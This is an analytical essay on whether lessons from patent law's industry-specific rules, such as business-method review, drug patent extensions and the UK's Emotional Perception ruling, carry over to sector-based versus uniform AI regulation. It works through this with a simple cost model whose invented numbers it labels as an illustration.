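The Congressional Research Service notes that someone could describe a computer program that controls a car's fuel injector as either an automotive invention or a computer invention. If Congress gave software patents a term of ten years and left other patents at twenty, a patent lawyer who wanted the longer term would claim an engine whose controller adjusts the flow of fuel. If the law favoured software instead, the lawyer could claim the same program as a method of processing data from sensors.

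A bill introduced in Congress in 2012 would have changed how courts handle lawsuits over patents on computer hardware and software, but not other patents. If a patent owner sued a car maker over the program that controls its fuel injectors, the two sides might first have had to argue about whether the case involved a computer patent.

Many patents are difficult to place in this way. Patents from the late 1990s fell into an average of 1.49 technology areas, which would mean that about half fell into two if none fell into more. Burk and Lemley attribute most of the increase in this average since the 1970s to software and biotechnology, the fields for which people most often propose special laws. The figure depends on how finely researchers divide technology, since broader categories would overlap less.

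Official classifications do not solve the problem. To estimate how many patents related to business methods, GAO counted every patent in any official class that included a patent challenged under the programme. By that measure, business-method patents made up more than 28% of all American patents issued in 2014, far more than most people would associate with banking or online shopping.

### Europe's "technical" test

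European patent law has had a boundary of this kind for much longer. The European Patent Convention, a treaty that is separate from the EU and still includes Britain, bars patents on computer programs and business methods "as such". Officials and judges have interpreted this to mean that an invention must have "technical character", a term the convention does not define.

For almost twenty years, Britain and the European Patent Office applied different tests for whether an invention was excluded from patenting. In *Aerotel* (2006), the English Court of Appeal told officials to ask what an invention added to existing knowledge, and to ignore anything it added in an excluded field. A month later, an appeal board of the European office rejected this approach. Under the office's "any hardware" test, an invention avoids the exclusion if it uses any physical equipment, however ordinary. The office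 does most of its filtering later, when it judges whether the invention is obvious. At that stage, according to the legal blog IPKat (2026), the office considers only the features that contribute to the invention's technical character.

The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) at least partly ended this disagreement. Emotional Perception had applied to patent a system that recommends music, videos or text likely to affect users emotionally in a similar way to something they already like. The system uses an artificial neural network, which learns by adjusting itself until its outputs match target examples. An official refused the application, the High Court overturned the refusal, and the Court of Appeal restored it, all applying the *Aerotel* guidance.

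In February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously abandoned that guidance and adopted the "any hardware" test. It held that a neural network is a computer program because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data, whatever machine runs it. Because the network has to run on some machine, though, the system as a whole was more than a program "as such". The court also refused to limit "computer" to conventional digital machines, since that would tie the law to today's dominant technology and leave out quantum computers. The broader definition should help the exclusion avoid the fate of the chip statute.

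The ruling makes the first question easy but leaves much of the difficulty for a later stage. Before officials consider whether an invention is new and not obvious, they must now set aside any features that do not contribute to its technical character. This "intermediate step" was new in Britain, and the judges had not heard detailed argument about it, so they sent the application back to the patent office. The court did not decide whether the invention was new or inventive, as the intellectual property association AIPPI emphasises, so after three appeals the company still did not know whether it could have a patent.

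Earlier British decisions suggest that much could depend on that step. The patent attorney firm Mathys & Squire (2026) lists business methods among the least successful kinds of application. In 2023 the British office refused a Google system for collecting statistics on shop visits while protecting people's privacy, because it considered the system a business method running on conventional computers. Google had made a similar argument in the United States when it said Unwired Planet's system for protecting location data belonged in the business-method programme. The inventions differed, but both outcomes depended on whether officials gave more weight to the software or to the commerce it might support.

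### Which lines held

| Special rule | What decides whether it applies | What happened to the line |
|---|---|---|
| Business-method review | Whether the patent is "financial" and not "technological" | Judges disagreed about both words |
| Chip protection | Whether someone copied a mask work | It stayed clear, but the technology moved on |
| Longer drug patents | Whether the product needed the FDA's approval | It held, though companies exploited related rules |
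| Immunity for doctors | Who performed the procedure | It held, with little to test it |
| European exclusion | Whether the invention has "technical character" | Britain changed its test after almost twenty years |

The legal boundaries that lasted depend on an event or a person that a court can identify without deciding what an invention is about. Drug patents are the best evidence, because a few extra months of protection for a successful drug can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which gave companies a strong reason to challenge a weak boundary. Boundaries based on the words "financial", "technological" and "technical" failed even though companies had less reason to challenge them, because lawyers could describe the same invention in more than one way.

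A statute can define its scope clearly and still cover the wrong things, as the chip statute did within a few years. The drug rule has avoided this problem because it does not describe any particular kind of medicine, so it applied to new biological drugs as companies developed them. It also relies on another agency, the FDA, which has already decided that the product needed approval and recorded the dates by the time a company asks for a longer patent. Disputes about what counts as a drug or a device still happen, but the FDA has scientists to settle them and would have to do so even without the patent rule.

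## How far do the patent lessons carry over to AI?

A brief search found no work that compares patent law with AI regulation as ways of setting rules for different industries. The closest works draw on patents more narrowly. Wang and colleagues borrow the term "perverse innovations", meaning products that obey the text of a rule but avoid its aim, from Dan Burk, who developed the theory of policy levers with Mark Lemley. In a Stanford working paper, Wang (2025) argues that patent law and AI regulation should be compatible in how they treat inventions made by AI, which is more about the content of the two laws than their design. A wider comparison has to start from the general theory of uniform and tailored law.

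### What one rule for everyone costs

Patents and copyrights give nearly the same rights to people who need very different amounts of protection. The law therefore protects some costly innovations too little and many cheap ones too much, as Carroll (2006) explains in *One for All*. He illustrates this uniformity cost with four innovations, A to D, each worth 50 to society if everyone can use it freely. People would create A without protection, but B needs level 1, C level 2 and D level 3. Each level of protection lowers the value of every innovation by 10, because higher prices shut out some users.

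| Level of protection for all four | Innovations that people create | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 50 |
| 1 | A and B | 80 |
| 2 | A, B and C | 90 |
| 3 | A, B, C and D | 80 |

A lawmaker who has to pick one level would pick 2. At that level, nobody creates D, which would have been worth 20, and users pay for protection that A didn't need. With a separate level for each innovation, the total value to society would be 50 + 40 + 30 + 20 = 140, which is 50 more than under the single level.

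Real lawmakers can't tailor rules this precisely. They don't know how an innovation will turn out, and innovators know more than lawmakers do about what it needs. Separate rules also cost money to run, and industries lobby over them. Carroll cites a survey in which research managers at 100 firms said a significant share of their inventions would have reached the market without patents, and the share varied greatly by industry. He notes that people with a stake in the outcome may give biased answers to a hypothetical question.

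Carroll separates mismatches within one class of work (Type I) from mismatches between industries (Type II). Sector rules for AI deal only with Type II. A medical regulator that wrote one rule for all medical AI would still treat a program that recommends exercises for back pain like one that calculates insulin doses. Medical device law reduces this problem by sorting products into risk classes, but this tailoring within the sector creates its own boundary disputes.

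He lists three ways to reduce uniformity cost: tailoring, flexible legal standards, and options, such as letting an owner choose whether to renew a right. Options carry over badly to AI because a company that chose lighter duties would be giving up other people's protection, whereas an owner who lets a patent lapse gives up their own right.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers decide its content in advance. A duty to drive carefully is a standard, because a court decides what it required after looking at the facts. (The technical standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the EU's AI Act are closer to rules in this sense.)

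*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. Rules usually cost more to write, since someone has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to use, for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends heavily on how many people will use the law. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 100 to write and 4 per use. The standard is cheaper below 300 uses, and the rule is cheaper above that. The United States has a handful of frontier developers, so officials could apply a flexible standard to each of them at modest cost. But thousands of firms will want to know whether their hiring software is accurate enough, and a standard would make each of them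 pay for its own answer.

The choice between a rule and a standard is separate from the choice between one law and many, and AI law already contains all four combinations.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Every field** | The EU presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | High-risk systems in the EU must be accurate to an "appropriate" level |
| **One field** | An American lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant about its decision | American weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" |

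The debate over computing thresholds has become confused because people mix up whether a law singles out a technology with whether it uses a rule or a standard. Wang and colleagues point out that when thresholds catch harmless systems or miss dangerous ones, the fault lies, strictly speaking, in using a rule, though critics often blame laws that single out a technology. A government could single out a technology and still use a standard, such as a requirement that language models have output filters that achieve some goal like fairness.

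### A simple model of the trade-off

The model below puts uniformity cost and the cost of disputes on the same scale. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, and neither Carroll nor Kaplow proposed it.

Three equally common uses of AI need rules of different strictness: 2 for summarising a bookshop's customer reviews, 5 for sorting loan documents and 8 for suggesting insulin doses. The loss from a badly fitting rule is the square of the gap between the strictness that a use needs and the strictness it gets, so a large gap does much more harm than a small one. The best single rule has a strictness of 5, and its average loss is

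(3² + 0² + 3²) ÷ 3 = 6 units per system.

Three tailored rules would fit perfectly. Spread over all systems, running each regime costs 0.5 units per system, and every boundary dispute costs 20. If *d* is the share of systems whose category someone disputes, then

cost of tailoring = (3 × 0.5) + 20*d*.

Tailoring is cheaper only if this comes to less than 6, which means that *d* must be below 22.5%.

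| Share of systems in dispute | Cost of tailoring | Cost of a single rule | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 6 | Tailored rules |
| 22.5% | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 30% | 7.5 | 6 | Single rule |

The threshold depends heavily on how much the uses differ. If they needed strictness levels of 4, 5 and 6, a single rule would lose only about 0.67 units, less than the cost of running three regimes, so tailoring would never be worthwhile. The threshold also depends on how much lawmakers know. If each tailored rule missed its target by 2, the threshold would fall from 22.5% to 2.5%. If lawmakers swapped the rules for the bookshop and the insulin software, the loss would be 24 units even without any disputes. Burk and Lemley accused the Federal Circuit of this kind of mistake in biotechnology and software.

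Nobody has measured the share of AI systems in dispute or what a dispute costs. The records of the business-method programme can't supply the share, because they cover only patents that somebody chose to challenge. The model can therefore show which facts matter, but not which design is better.

### When one model falls in all three fields

Suppose that the bookshop, the lender and the maker of the insulin software all use the same general-purpose model. If the law regulates the model according to its field, people can dispute how every such model is classified, and no classification works well. Treating the model as medical would impose a strictness of 8 on all three uses and raise the average loss to 15 units. Treating it as a bookshop tool would also lose 15, because the insulin software would get far too little scrutiny. Applying the lender's rule would produce the same loss of 6 as the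 single rule, plus the cost of three regimes and a dispute over classification.

If applications are classified one by one instead, the original calculation holds, and tailoring is still cheaper when people dispute fewer than 22.5% of applications. They would probably dispute a larger share than for task-specific AI, though, because an assistant built on a language model can move between fields when a user types a different request, whereas software that reads mammograms stays in one field.

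### Where AI resembles patents

Labels are even less stable for general-purpose AI than for patents. A patent's text rarely changes after the patent office grants it, but a customer can change what an AI product is for after buying it. For example, a recruitment agency can tell a chat assistant to rank applicants.

An AI developer also gives up less than a patent owner does by choosing a convenient label. A lawyer who claims a fuel-injection program only as part of an engine gives up the chance to sue people who use the program in something else. A developer who says its chatbot has no medical purpose loses very little, because people will keep asking it about chest pain. Officials can counter this by judging a product on how people use it, but only if they can get evidence of that use.

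Burk and Lemley's worry about lobbying plausibly applies to the EU's special treatment of machinery, which unions blame partly on the industry. Governments also have more freedom to exempt an industry from AI rules than from patent rules, because AI law has no equivalent of the TRIPS agreement to prevent it.

A single AI law would not prevent lobbying either. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they are better organised than the public, which is harmed by bad rules. Under one patent statute, drug companies and phone makers at least oppose each other. A duty on frontier models would fall on a few developers with fairly similar interests, so there would be less opposition among them. Their customers might provide some, as healthcare groups did when they asked the FDA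 to hold technology companies responsible for their models.

Statutes about technology also become outdated, whether or not they single out one technology. The American law on chip layouts was too specific to keep up with changes in manufacturing. Crootof and Ard describe the opposite mistake in *Structuring Techlaw*. Two treaties applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, although the two have different abilities and weaknesses. Navies widely ignored the rules in the Second World War, yet the treaties technically still bind the countries that joined them.

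The AI Act was nearly outdated before it became law, because the original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy opposed stricter rules for some of these models, partly because they thought the Act should regulate uses and stay neutral between technologies. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* concludes that adding the chapter, despite departing from neutrality, significantly improved the Act's scope and its chances of lasting. That conclusion rests on the Act's text and policy documents, so it is weak evidence of how well the chapter works in practice. But it does undermine the common assumption that technology-neutral laws always last longer.

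Governments can slow this ageing by making the details of their rules easy to change. The European Commission can update the AI Act's computing threshold without a new statute. American agencies may find updates harder. Dickinson reports that the procedures for writing regulations have become so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly issue informal guidance instead.

### Where the comparison breaks down

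A patent is a private right, and its owner decides whether to enforce it. Carroll notes that an unnecessary patent on a toy does society no harm if nobody wants the toy. Companies can also bargain over patents, and in a later chapter, *Tailoring Intellectual Property Rights to Reduce Uniformity Cost*, he says licensing removes some of the harm of uniform rights. AI rules are mostly public duties. A phone maker can buy a licence to a patent that blocks its product, but a bookshop can't pay a regulator to release it from a pointless rule. In this respect, a badly fitting rule is likely to do more damage in AI than in patent law.

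Figures on patent lawsuits are a poor guide to what boundary disputes over AI would cost. Much of the cost of patent cases comes from owners' power to stop a rival's sales or demand payment, and few AI rules give a private party that power. Disputes over AI categories will more often result in legal advice, delayed products and features that companies leave out, none of which anyone counts. A regulator can also answer some questions before a product goes on sale, which should be cheaper than a trial.

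Mistakes in patent law usually cost money, and a court can often order someone to pay it back. Patients who can't afford an overpriced drug are an important exception. Nobody can reverse a deadly epidemic or a missile strike on the wrong building. Wang and colleagues note that in such cases the aim may be to make something impossible and not merely illegal.

To represent irreversible harm in the model, suppose that a rule that is too lax does three times as much damage as one that is equally too strict. The strictness of the best single rule then rises from 5 to 6.2, and its average loss rises from 6 to 9.6 units, partly because the bookshop now faces a rule meant for much more dangerous uses. Tailoring would do better than the single rule as long as people disputed fewer than 40.5% of systems. But putting a system in the wrong category would also do more harm. If the insulin software were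 put in the bookshop's category, the loss would be 108 units instead of 36. Irreversible harm therefore makes tailoring more valuable, provided that officials put the dangerous systems in the right category.

The institutions differ too. As Carroll describes, the Federal Circuit and the Supreme Court share exclusive power over appeals in cases that arise under the Patent Act. Their decisions, good or bad, therefore affect every industry at once, as *eBay* and the automatic injunctions before it did. AI has many regulators, so a mistake by the FDA need not spread to bank supervisors, and regulators could learn from one another's results. But because no single body hears all the cases, the same words could come to mean different things in different fields without anyone deciding that they should.

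Medicine, finance and defence also had their own regulators long before AI. Officials would have to decide whether a product is a medical device even without an AI law, so sector rules for AI are responsible only for the disputes they add. Suppose people dispute the category of 30% of systems, but officials would have to settle two-thirds of those disputes anyway under older laws. Sector rules then add disputes over only 10% of systems, and the cost of tailoring in the model falls from 7.5 units to 3.5.

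The patent record therefore probably overstates the cost of tailoring rules for products such as mammogram readers and credit scorecards, whose legal category was already fairly clear. It is a better guide to categories that lawmakers invented for AI, such as "systemic risk", and to products that fit no older category, such as a chatbot that people consult about their health. A horizontal law also needs some new categories. The EU had to define "AI system", "general-purpose" and "high-risk" before its Act could apply to anything, and lawyers dispute all three. The model assumes that a single rule causes no disputes, so it underestimates the cost of a single rule.

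### One law applied with discretion

Burk and Lemley would keep one patent statute and let judges vary its effects. A similar AI law might require developers and deployers to take precautions in proportion to the harm they could cause, and leave regulators to decide what that means in a hospital or a bank. Britain's five principles are a weaker version of this.

Kaplow's analysis suggests that such a law would suit frontier developers better than most other firms. A company that spends a billion dollars on research has the money to discuss its precautions with officials. A clinic with ten employees can't easily predict what "proportionate" means, and it may overspend or hope that nobody checks. Crootof and Ard add that neutral law moves power from those who write laws to those who interpret them. In patent law the interpreter is mainly one specialist court, but in AI it would be dozens of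 agencies, some with few staff who understand the models.

*eBay* suggests how to make discretion more predictable, since its test did not require judges to define an industry. Without having to define "healthcare", an AI regulator could ask whether anyone can undo the harm from a mistake and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. The OCC's framework for bank examiners already takes a similar approach.

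Another possibility is a general rule with exemptions considered at regular intervals. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but every three years anyone affected can ask for an exemption. Crootof and Ard report that fourteen classes of works have received exemptions this way. An AI law could similarly make industries argue for their exemptions in public on a fixed timetable, which would at least bring the lobbying into the open. This would favour companies that can afford to take part each time, and three years is a long wait when developers replace their leading models within months.

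Dickinson would rely on judges' discretion under existing law. He thinks contract, criminal and accident law can deal with AI much as they dealt with the printing press and the lift, and that new statutes should be rare because lawmakers can't predict technology. This is persuasive for fraud, where the victim can identify a loss and sue, but much less so for harms that no court can put right afterwards. The Federal Circuit's record in biotechnology also doesn't suggest that judges predict technology better than lawmakers do.

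### A common duty on models, with sector rules for uses

Under this design, a developer would test its AI model and report serious failures however its customers used it, and sector regulators would judge the applications. No one would have to decide which field an AI model belongs to, the question that caused the worst results in the model above. Someone would also be responsible for flaws that appear in several fields at once.

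Having one body test the general-purpose model for all three regimes would save less money than supporters might hope. Suppose that this testing accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 units that each regime costs. Sharing it would cut total running costs from 1.5 units to 0.9, but would raise the threshold for disputes only from 22.5% to 25.5%. The better argument for shared testing is that the different uses share the model's flaws, which the calculation leaves out because it treats each use separately.

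The design needs a boundary between the model and the application, and people will dispute that boundary too, especially when a company has fine-tuned someone else's model. A duty would have some of the clarity of the patent extensions that depend on FDA approval if it began when a developer released a model or when the developer's research spending passed a set figure. If the duty instead depended on whether a model is "capable" or "general", then to make it similarly clear, lawmakers would have to tie those words to a test that others could repeat.

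This design also needs sector rules to work. Suppose lawmakers set the common duty at a strictness of 2, enough for the bookshop, and expect sector regulators to add whatever else a use needs. The insulin software gets the rest of its scrutiny from medical device law. A general chatbot that people ask about their insulin doses may get no extra scrutiny, and in the model each such use would lose 36 units, six times the average loss under a single rule. Lawmakers could make the common duty stricter to cover these uses, but that would also burden every harmless use of the AI model.
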